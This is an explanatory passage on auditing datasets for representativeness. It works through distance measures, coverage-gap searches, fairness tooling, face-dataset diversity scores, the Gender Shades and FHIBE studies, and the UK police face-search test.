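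Total variation distance adds up the differences over all groups. With p for a group's share of the population and q for its share of the sample,

total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

For the gym sample this is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.02) = 0.20. The company would have to replace 200 of the 1,000 recordings to match its users' ages.

Kullback–Leibler divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

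KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

This is the average of the negated log ratios from the previous section, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the online sample, the three younger bands together contribute −0.048 and the oldest band contributes 0.05 × ln(50), or 0.196, so the divergence is 0.148.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic applies to variables with an order, such as age, and compares running totals:

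KS = largest value of |share of the sample below x − share of the population below x|

On campus, 50% of volunteers are under 40, compared with 40% of users; 65% are under 60, compared with 70%; and 98% are under 80, compared with 95%. The largest gap is 0.10. With exact ages, the company could calculate the largest gap without age bands.

| Measure | Gym | Online | Campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest representation ratio | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
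| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| KL, population to sample | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| KL, sample to population | 0.094 | 0.046 | 0.081 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The online sample is by far the best by total variation and the worst by KL. Total variation limits how far an average can be off. If the company tests a finished detector on people with the online sample's age mix, the measured error rate will be within 4.9 percentage points of the rate for users of all ages, assuming the volunteers in each band resemble the users in it. The detector could still fail for everybody over 80. KL is high because one age group is almost absent, which surely matters more for a fall detector than the error in the average.

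KL also depends on its direction. Swapping p and q in the formula ranks the online sample best of the three again, because the nearly absent group then has a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.05. If the online panel lost its one volunteer over 80, KL from population to sample would become infinite, while KL from sample to population would stay at about 0.05. An auditor looking for missing groups therefore needs KL from population to sample. However, it is infinite whether the missing group makes up half of the population or a thousandth.

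The gym and campus samples have similar total variation, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is twice as large for the gym. The campus sample has too many people under 40 and too few between 40 and 59, and these errors partly cancel in the running total.

### Gaps between attributes

So far the company has checked only age. Suppose it now finds a fourth supplier, who recruited older volunteers through a veterans' club and most of the younger ones at a nursing college:

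| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 110 | 290 |
| 40–59 | 90 | 210 |
| 60–79 | 250 | 0 |
| 80 and over | 50 | 0 |

Half of the volunteers are women, and each age band makes up the same share of the volunteers as of the users. All four measures therefore give perfect scores for sex and for age. But the sample contains no women over 60, who make up 15% of the users if women are half of every age band.

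In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a systematic search for such gaps. They call a combination of attribute values a pattern. A pattern can leave some attributes open, so "women", "aged 60–79" and "women aged 60–79" are all patterns. A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a minimum the user sets.

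If a pattern is uncovered, so is every more specific version of it. For example, a dataset with too few older women must also have too few older widowed women. To keep the list short, the search returns only maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns whose more general versions are all covered. With a minimum of 30, the veterans-and-nurses sample has two: women aged 60–79 and women aged 80 and over.

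The same rule speeds up the search. The fastest of the three algorithms in the paper starts from the pattern that matches everybody and adds one value at a time until it reaches an uncovered pattern. It then removes values one by one as long as the pattern remains uncovered. The result is a maximal uncovered pattern, and the algorithm can skip every pattern more general or more specific than it.

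Asudeh and colleagues tried this on records of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published. Sex, age band, race and marital status have 2 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 224 possible combinations, so the data averaged about 31 people per combination. When they required at least 10 people per pattern, every individual attribute value was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which specified just two attributes. The data included two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

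### Why no sample covers everything

Each new yes/no attribute doubles the number of possible combinations. Collecting 30 examples of each combination would take about 31,000 people for 10 attributes, 31 million for 20, and 16 billion for 29, which is about twice the number of people alive. These figures assume that people are spread evenly across the combinations, which they never are.

A test on 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 yes/no attributes and a minimum of 50 matching listings per pattern found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, most of which specified five or six attributes. The small sample explains much of this. Even if every attribute split the listings in half independently, a pattern with four attributes would match about 62 listings and one with five would match about 31, so gaps at five attributes were unavoidable. The one uncovered attribute value and the fewer than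 40 uncovered pairs of values are more informative.

The list of gaps can be too long to manage. Asudeh and colleagues construct a table with as many rows as columns, in which the number of maximal uncovered patterns grows exponentially with the table's size. With 20 rows and 20 columns, there are 184,776 such patterns.

They therefore recommend choosing a depth, such as all pairs of attributes, and collecting data until every combination down to that depth is covered. One new person can fill several gaps. Finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, so their method repeatedly picks the kind of person who would fill the most remaining gaps. For the defendants, it needed only five profiles, including widowed people over 60 of "other" race, to include all the missing pairs.

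Someone who knows the subject also has to remove impossible combinations, such as pregnant men. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairs of a class and a visual concept have no coverage in the training data. Many of these pairs presumably describe birds that don't exist.

Growth in the number of combinations also affects distances. Over the eight combinations of sex and age, the veterans-and-nurses sample has a total variation of 0.30, so the missing women do affect the measure when it is computed on both attributes together. But suppose there are ten yes/no attributes, all 1,024 combinations are equally common, and the company draws 1,024 users at random. About 37% of the combinations will be empty by chance, and the total variation will be about 0.37. This fair sample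 would therefore have a higher total variation than the one with no women over 60.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a different distance, the largest difference between a subgroup's share of the sample and its share of the population, over all subgroups defined by fixing one or more attributes. For the veterans-and-nurses sample, this distance is 0.125, because women aged 60–79 are missing and men of that age are overrepresented by the same amount. Unlike total variation, it identifies the subgroup responsible.

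The number of samples this measure needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for total variation it grows exponentially. Even so, the formula for the formal guarantee requires about 76,000 samples from each side for ten attributes, and 140,000 for twenty, to keep the true distance within 0.05 of the measured one with 90% confidence. The measure also shares a weakness with total variation, because leaving out a group that makes up 1% of the population adds at most 0.01 to that group's discrepancy.

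### When an uncovered group is a problem

Asudeh and colleagues tested whether gaps matter by training a decision tree to predict which defendants in ProPublica's data had reoffended. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and trained with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others. With none in the training data, accuracy for the 20 test cases was below 50%. It rose as more Hispanic women were added, with gains slowing at about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

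With 20 test cases, each person changes the result by five percentage points, so the exact values mean little. The experiment also only weakly supports the usual minimum of 20 to 50 examples per group. That rule of thumb comes from survey research, where the aim is to estimate an average. A neural network that has to learn what a group's falls look like may need far more examples.

The damage also depends on how much the missing group differs from the rest. When Asudeh and colleagues removed all women whose race was recorded as "other", accuracy for those women was 39%, compared with 59% for men of "other" race after they were removed in the same way.

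Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which several models learned from sample points whether a position in a picture was inside the outline of a cat. When the training data had no points around one ear, the models drew the outline straight across the gap and missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with less than 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline made only about 4% difference, because the models could fill it in from the surrounding points. A coverage test finds places where a model has little evidence, but some of those gaps will be harmless.

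### What the software computes

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a component of Amazon's cloud platform AWS, computes eight measures on a dataset before training. The first is what AWS calls class imbalance, although it concerns groups and not labels:

CI = (n_a − n_d) / (n_a + n_d)

Here n_a and n_d are the sizes of the two groups. For the gym sample, split at age 60, CI is (850 − 150)/1,000 = 0.70. AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)* describes zero as balanced and suggests rebalancing if the imbalance is significant. The watch's users have a CI of 0.40, but Clarify's formula doesn't use that information.

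The second measure compares labels. If q_a and q_d are the proportions of positive labels in the two groups,

DPL = q_a − q_d

Suppose the gym's younger volunteers agreed to stage falls, so that 510 of their 850 recordings contain a fall, compared with 15 of the 150 recordings from people over 60. The difference in proportions of labels is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A detector trained on these recordings might learn that older people seldom fall.

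AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* says that the other six measures, which include total variation, KL and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, compare the labels of two groups within the dataset. A low KL in a Clarify report therefore means that the two groups have similar labels. It doesn't measure whether the dataset resembles the population. With yes/no labels, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov both equal the absolute value of DPL. The formula in AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* takes the largest gap in any single category instead of the usual largest gap between running totals. For the ages in the campus sample, it would give 0.15 instead of 0.10.

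Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the measures as standard arithmetic that users can reproduce with ordinary Python libraries. That is true of everything in this section except the search for uncovered patterns and the subgroup discrepancy.

DataEval, a Python toolkit for checking datasets, covers more ground. It needs metadata, such as the sensor, location or time of day for each image, to compute two scores:

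- **Balance** measures how much a metadata factor reveals about the label. It is their mutual information divided by the average of their two entropies, so 0 means no association and 1 a complete one.
- **Diversity** measures how evenly the samples are spread over a factor's values, with a rescaled Simpson index or Shannon evenness.

For the gym recordings, the balance score between age group (under or over 60) and label is 0.13. DataEval's *Bias Tutorial* suggests investigating values near or above 0.5, so this score would not be flagged, even though the share of falls differs by 50 percentage points between the groups. The score is low because people over 60 make up 15% of the sample and mutual information averages over the whole sample, so an association confined to a small group is easy to miss.

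Like Pielou's evenness, the diversity score is highest when all groups have equal shares, so a sample that exactly matched the users' shares in the four age bands would score only about 0.72 on the Simpson version.

DataEval's coverage score has little in common with Asudeh's. It requires no categories, only an embedding of each image, and flags images with few neighbours. One version flags every image with fewer than a chosen number of others within a fixed radius. The other ranks images by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour and flags a set percentage with the largest distances. Because that percentage is the same however good the dataset is, the second version is useful for finding isolated images but not for judging the dataset as a whole. Neither version can flag images that are missing from the dataset.

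DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* partly addresses this with a completeness score, which is the effective number of dimensions that the embeddings use, divided by the number available. Its example is a set of vehicle photographs that covers cities, suburbs and countryside well, but only in daylight. A low score might be a sign of a gap, but a person would still have to work out that night photographs were missing. DataEval leaves practitioners to judge how the dataset compares with real operating conditions.

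Other tools examine a model's outputs. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, uses the correct answers, the model's predictions and each person's group to calculate accuracy or any other measure separately for each group, as Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* explains. IBM's AI Fairness 360 makes similar comparisons between two groups that the user designates as privileged and unprivileged. These tools can reveal a model's failures, which no check on the training data can do. They also reveal some gaps in the data. In an example in *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a combination of two attributes with no members gets the result "NaN", for "not a number".

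But output checks depend on the test data. Companies often split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so both have the same gaps. If a fall detector were trained and tested on the veterans-and-nurses sample, its result for women over 60 would be "NaN". If the sample had nobody over 80, that age band would not appear in the results unless the developer had listed it beforehand.

### Auditing without group labels

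Most of these methods need a group label for every example, but photographs and posts from the internet rarely have one. For a single dataset, the obvious solution is to label a random sample. If half the people in a collection are women, a random sample of 1,000 images estimates their share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, regardless of the collection's size.

This becomes expensive with many collections, or with one that keeps changing. *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples* (Keswani and Celis, 2021) proposes labelling about 50 examples once and reusing them for every collection of the same type. Its method, DivScore, calculates how similar the collection's items are on average to the labelled examples from each of two groups.

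Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 between two images of men or two images of women, and 0.5 between an image of a man and one of a woman. In a collection that is 70% men, the average similarity to the male examples is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and to the female examples it is 0.59. Subtracting 0.5 from each and dividing by 0.3 gives the shares of men and women, 0.7 and 0.3. DivScore returns the difference between these shares, 0.4.

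How well the method works depends on how well the similarity measure separates the groups. Keswani and Celis tested it on portraits of parliamentarians from six countries, using embeddings from a standard image network. For gender, average similarity was 0.35 higher within groups than between them, and the estimates were close to the truth. For skin tone, the difference was only 0.08, and the estimates varied widely from one set of 50 examples to another. Choosing the examples that best distinguish the groups raised the differences to 0.96 for gender and 0.34 for skin tone. The estimates then varied less but no longer centred on the true value.

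For skin tone, labelling 50 random images from each collection gave smaller errors than DivScore with randomly chosen examples, so DivScore's advantage is that it requires less labelling. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak. For gender, it allowed an error of up to 5 on a scale from −1 to 1, though the actual errors were below 0.5. The labelled examples must also resemble the collection, so portraits are no use for auditing full-length photographs. Keswani and Celis also warn that examples chosen to separate men from women as sharply as possible may leave out transgender people.

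Another approach is to find the groups by clustering the data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) clustered the embeddings of chest X-rays and found 15 subgroups. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across these subgroups, but only from 10% to 24% across subgroups based on the recorded metadata. Clustering can therefore reveal unrecorded differences, but someone has to work out what the X-rays in each cluster have in common, and the method cannot detect groups of patients who are absent from the data.

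Finding the cases missing from a dataset requires a description of what it should contain. In *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020) have engineers write this description. They demonstrated the method on 50,000 drawings of circles and squares, specifying the sizes, positions and brightness that the dataset should include. They then generated 10,000 artificial drawings across these ranges and tested a model trained on the real ones. They took the model's uncertainty about whether a drawing was a circle or a square as a sign that the real dataset lacked such drawings.

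When checked against the true positions, sizes and brightness, the best models assigned lower certainty to a drawing of a kind missing from the dataset than to a familiar one about 85% of the time. The dataset turned out to be mostly large, bright shapes in the middle of the picture. The method needs no labels for size, position or brightness. It can detect cases missing from the dataset, but only if engineers can simulate them, and simulating circles is much easier than simulating an 80-year-old's fall.

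## Face datasets scored with ecological diversity indices

Researchers began to score face datasets for diversity soon after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial face-analysis software. The audit first examined who appeared in two datasets used to test such software. IJB-A, a US government dataset from 2015, held pictures of 500 public figures and was supposed to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, was used to test software that guesses sex and age. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the people in both datasets by sex and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

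They then built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had a high proportion of women, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the skin-type scale. Applying exp(H), the effective number of groups, to the shares in each dataset gives the last row of this table:

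| | IJB-A | Adience | Parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |
| Effective number of groups | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The score clearly separates the new test set from the older two. But Adience scores slightly higher than IJB-A despite a smaller share of darker-skinned people (13.8% against 20.4%), because it has a better balance of women and men.

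### What the audit found

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial services that guess a person's sex. The error rates were:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

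The paper defines the error rate as the share of "female" or "male" guesses that were wrong, but its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of each group that the service misclassified.

A less balanced test set would have hidden much of the problem. If the test set had matched IJB-A's mix of people and the error rate in each group had stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

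One possible explanation was picture quality, since the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. The services there misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women and at most 4% of lighter-skinned women. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in photography between countries.

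The audit could not show that training data caused the errors, because none of the three companies said what data it had used. IJB-A and Adience were test sets, so their make-up only hints at what the companies trained on. Face++ also made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, which skin colour alone doesn't explain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. This is plausible, but an outsider who sees only the services' answers can't test it.

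In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The rate for this group was higher at two companies the first audit had not covered, at 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

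IBM and Microsoft both stressed the role of better data in their improvements. But they did not publish the make-up of the new data or separate its effect from that of other changes, so the improvement is only weak evidence that gaps in the training sample had caused the errors. Their software may also have improved more on formal portraits like these than on everyday photographs. IBM's own test gave an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women, partly because it left out every guess with a confidence below 99%.

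### IBM's million faces

IBM released a dataset in 2019 to help researchers study such gaps. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) argue that age, sex and skin colour don't capture all the ways faces differ. They therefore measured many other features and scored each one with the Shannon and Simpson indices.

The images came from YFCC-100M, a collection of about 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr. IBM kept only colour photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse, and ran software to find the faces in them. It then discarded faces that were blurred, smaller than 50 by 50 pixels or turned away from the camera, which left about 970,000.

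Nobody selected these faces to represent a population. Merler and colleagues acknowledge that Flickr's users are a skewed group and expect the dataset to be skewed too. The filtering could have added to the skew, because IBM dropped any face that its software failed to process. Buolamwini and Gebru had warned that if a face detector misses some kinds of people more often, any dataset collected with it will have too few of them.

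IBM applied ten "coding schemes" with 47 measurements in total. Each index needs categories, so IBM divided the range of each measurement into between two and seven bins. Simpson D in this table is the inverse form, 1/Σp², and exp(H) comes from the paper's Shannon scores:

| Scheme | Simpson D | exp(H) | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Face distances (8), such as upper-lip height | 5.8–5.9 | 5.9 | 6 |
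| 2. Face "areas" (12), in fact heights and widths | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 3. Face ratios (8), such as nose width to height | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 4. Symmetry (2) | 5.0–5.5 | 5.4–5.7 | 6 |
| 5. Contrast of lips, eyes and eyebrows with nearby skin (9) | 5.7–5.9 | 5.8–5.9 | 6 |
| 6. Skin colour | 5.3 | 5.9 | 7 |
| 7. Age, predicted by a model | 4.4 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 8. Gender, predicted by a model | 3.4 | 4.4 | 6 |
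| 9. Gender, judged by people | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9. Age, judged by people | 4.4 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 10. Pose | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10. Distance between the eyes, in pixels | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 10. Size of the face in the picture | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6 |

The paper makes a mistake in explaining the indices. For 20 classes of equal size, it gives a Shannon H of 2.999 and a Simpson D of 2.563. H is nearly right, since ln 20 is 2.996, but D should be 20, because each class has a share of 0.05, Σp² is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, and D is 1/Σp². The paper's Simpson evenness of 1.0 for the same example also requires D to be 20, because evenness is D divided by the number of classes. The mistake doesn't seem to affect the dataset's own scores. For instance, people judged the faces to be almost equally split between men and women, and D for that split is 2.000, which is correct.

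### What a high score on a facial measurement means

The face measurements score higher than age and gender, and Merler and colleagues conclude that the measurements capture information that age and gender do not. That may well be true, but the scores are poor evidence for it because the maximum score depends on the number of bins. The maximum is 2 for a split into men and women and 6 for a measurement in six bins. On evenness, which adjusts for the number of bins, the gender labels score higher than any face measurement.

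The scores also depend on where the bin boundaries fall. All 28 measurements in the first three schemes score between 5.83 and 5.90 out of 6, a suspiciously narrow range. A bell-shaped measurement would score only about 3.7 if it were divided into six equally wide bins covering three standard deviations on either side of the average. IBM therefore probably set the boundaries so that each bin held a similar number of faces. With such boundaries, almost any collection, even one from a single town, would score close to 6.

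A second dataset supports this reading. Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis*, computed the same indices for 41,036 images of 1,045 actors, musicians, politicians and other public figures. The Simpson scores for their face ratios were between 5.5 and 5.9, almost as high as for IBM's million faces. These scores are a poor guide to who is in a dataset, because they barely differ between a thousand celebrities and the users of Flickr.

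The Simpson D scores for age aren't directly comparable, because the two datasets use different numbers of age categories. The celebrity dataset scores 59.6, with Georgopoulos and colleagues treating each year from 0 to 100 as a category, while IBM's scores 4.4 with seven age groups. Georgopoulos and colleagues describe the celebrity dataset as significantly more diverse in age, but dividing each score by its number of categories gives 0.59 for the celebrity dataset and 0.63 for IBM's. Shannon evenness is higher for the celebrity dataset, at 0.92 to 0.86, so it isn't clear which has the more even spread of ages.

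Skin colour is more informative, since the celebrities score 3.2 and IBM's faces 5.3, though again with slightly different numbers of bins. IBM calculated skin colour from the pixels as an angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π

L is lightness and b is yellowness. If a patch of skin has an L of 65 and a b of 15, the angle is 45°. If dimmer light lowers L to 50, the angle for the same person drops to 0°. Some of the measured diversity in skin colour could therefore come from differences in lighting. The diversity score would also be the same if the darkest and lightest bins swapped their shares.

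Merler and colleagues suggest that the score of 4.4 classes for the model's gender predictions may reflect "sub-classes" of gender. A simpler explanation is that the score reflects how the model's outputs were spread, since the model gave each face a number between 0 and 1 and IBM divided that range into six bins. Merler and colleagues thought the age-prediction model was unlikely to be fair because it had learned from a narrow dataset, and they used the same kind of model for gender.

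The researchers were cautious about how developers should use the scores, and did not claim that every measurement should be as diverse and even as possible. That caution is right, because a dataset needs enough people from each group that will use the software, not equal numbers of narrow and wide noses. None of the 28 face measurements shows how many people from each group a dataset includes.

### Consent and the lawsuits

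Whoever holds the rights to a photograph grants its Creative Commons licence, so the licence doesn't show that the people pictured agreed to have their faces measured. In January 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* describes one complaint, which accused the company of collecting, storing and sharing facial scans of more than a million people. IBM argued that the act excludes photographs. According to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*, the judge was not persuaded and let most of the case proceed.

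Other suits targeted companies that had obtained the dataset. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Microsoft and Amazon won, mainly because the relevant events had not happened primarily in Illinois. The courts also found that neither company had used the dataset to train or improve its face recognition, so neither had profited unjustly from it.

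Google won a similar ruling in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint. In October 2025 the two sides announced a settlement without disclosing its terms, as MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) reports. None of these outcomes resolved whether IBM was entitled to measure the faces without consent.

### Do diversity scores predict how a model behaves?

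IBM scored its dataset but did not test whether the scores predicted anything about models trained on it. *Biased Heritage*, the 2025 study of facial-expression datasets, ran such a test for the gender and race of the people pictured. It started from AffectNet, a collection of internet photographs labelled with seven expressions, such as happy, angry and neutral. Another model, FairFace, estimated each person's apparent gender and race. The researchers cut AffectNet down until every group was equally common within each expression, then drew unbalanced training sets from the result in three ways:

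- They changed one group's share in every expression at once, from none of the faces to all of them.
- They changed the group's share only among happy faces.
- They changed its share among angry and sad faces in opposite directions. At one extreme, all the angry faces were women and all the sad ones were men.

Each of the three methods had eleven levels for gender and eleven for race, which made 66 set-ups. The researchers trained the same image network three times on each set-up, producing 198 models. Within the gender tests and within the race tests, the training sets had practically the same size and mix of expressions, so differences between the models came from who was in the pictures, apart from random variation. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence about cause than an audit of finished products.

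The researchers scored each training set with the effective number of groups, Shannon evenness, Cramér's V (the strength of the link between group and label) and the overlap between the actual group shares and equal shares. They compared these scores with seven measures of model bias using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the set-ups in the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated.

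Across all 66 set-ups, the measures of group shares barely correlated with model bias, with coefficients between −0.15 and 0.15. Cramér's V correlated much more strongly, with coefficients from 0.53 to 0.70.

Group shares may still matter, because two thirds of the set-ups changed who appeared with a particular expression and left the overall shares much closer to equal, which a measure of overall shares could hardly detect. In the set-ups that changed a group's share across all expressions, the gap from equal shares had a correlation of 0.83 with overall disparity, a measure of model bias. Overall disparity is how far the model's recognition rate for each group falls below its rate for the best-recognised group. Two of the seven measures still showed almost no relationship.

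Evenness remained a weak predictor of model bias in these set-ups because its score jumps when a group disappears completely, as it did when the Welsh recordings were deleted. Without the set-ups at the two extremes, evenness predicted bias about as well as the other measures of group shares.

Cramér's V had a limitation too. It was higher for training sets with skewed happy faces than for those with skewed angry and sad faces, even though the latter produced more biased models on most measures. Skewed training sets also made the models less accurate overall, especially when the skew linked a group to an expression. The error rate rose by up to 5% when women were missing from the affected expression.

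*Biased Heritage* concludes that people who build expression datasets should worry more about links between groups and expressions than about perfect overall balance. The evidence supports this for this task, but it comes from one image source and one type of network, and FairFace's race labels are often wrong. Rank correlation shows only whether two measures rise together, so even a correlation of 0.83 doesn't show how many more mistakes a less diverse dataset will cause.

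### A benchmark built with consent

Sony's AI research division tried to avoid the problems of scraped photographs by asking people for their pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw their pictures at any time without losing their payment. Median pay for the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage. Software painted over bystanders and details such as number plates, and staff checked every image.

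Sony collected 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent roughly $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. Together, that comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. FHIBE is for testing models, and Xiang and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to collect data this way on the scale that training requires.

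Its regional make-up is almost the reverse of that of older datasets such as COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs:

| | FHIBE | COCO (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| Effective number of regions | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The two datasets are equally diverse when measured by the effective number of regions. Anyone choosing between them on that score alone would overlook the purpose of FHIBE, which is to include people whom other datasets leave out.

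Coverage is still thin for narrow groups. Age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin type together define 1,234 groups in FHIBE, with a median of nine images each. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups on which existing models did best and worst, they therefore used only groups with at least ten people. The models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied. One face detector did best on women of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type, and another on women of African ancestry with the second-lightest. (The dataset records pronouns, so "women" here means people who use "she".)

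FHIBE's detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. Three face-verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for women. Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of women's hairstyles, and suggest making the models less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they had trouble with grey and white facial hair. These associations were found in test images, so they don't establish what was missing from the models' training data.

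The test images can also give misleading results. People in FHIBE usually stand near the camera and in the middle of the picture, and on many tasks models made fewer errors on it than on scraped photographs. Software that detects people was more accurate on darker skin when tested on FHIBE, but more accurate on lighter skin when tested on FACET, another fairness test set. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on factors such as a person's pose and how much of the body was hidden. When they compared only pictures in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones for one detector.

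## The UK police face search: testing a system whose training data is closed

British police can search for a suspect's face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images (photographs police take of people they detain). The company Cognitec supplies the search software, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. A mistake by this software can make an innocent person a suspect, whereas the software in *Gender Shades* only guessed people's sex.

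The test measured those mistakes separately for each group. But the published results include nothing about the faces Cognitec used for training, so any evidence linking the mistakes to gaps in the training sample is indirect.

### How a face search works

An officer starts with a probe image of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a security camera or a video doorbell. The software compares it with each image in the reference database and scores their similarity. It then returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring images that meet the match threshold, up to a set number. A trained operator looks at the candidates and passes a convincing match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

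The software may fail to return the person in the probe image even when they are in the database. If the person isn't in the database, anyone it returns is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate.

The reference database of custody images is separate from the training sample. Cognitec's software learned to compare faces before police began using it to search those images, so a balanced database doesn't make up for unbalanced training.

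### What the test found

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reports the test results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It had photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and smartphone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors.

The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody images for the reference database, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). The database gets the highest possible scores for six groups on the ecological indices, with an effective number of six and an evenness of 1.

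The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513, so the software could find people from every group almost perfectly. But without a threshold, a search for an absent person also returns a full list of strangers. The results with a threshold were:

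| Threshold | True match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

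At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 4.0% for Asian volunteers, 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for White volunteers. Campaigners say the software is 100 times more likely to produce a false positive for an Asian face than for a White one. That is correct at 0.8, but the White rate comes from roughly 1,600 searches, so it amounts to about one false match. At 0.7, the ratio of the Asian rate to the White rate is only about 4, even though the difference has grown from 4 percentage points to 32. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is a poor summary of it.

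The 9.9% figure for Black women is imprecise because it comes from only 60 people. Its standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Even 5% is well above the 0.4% rate for Black men.

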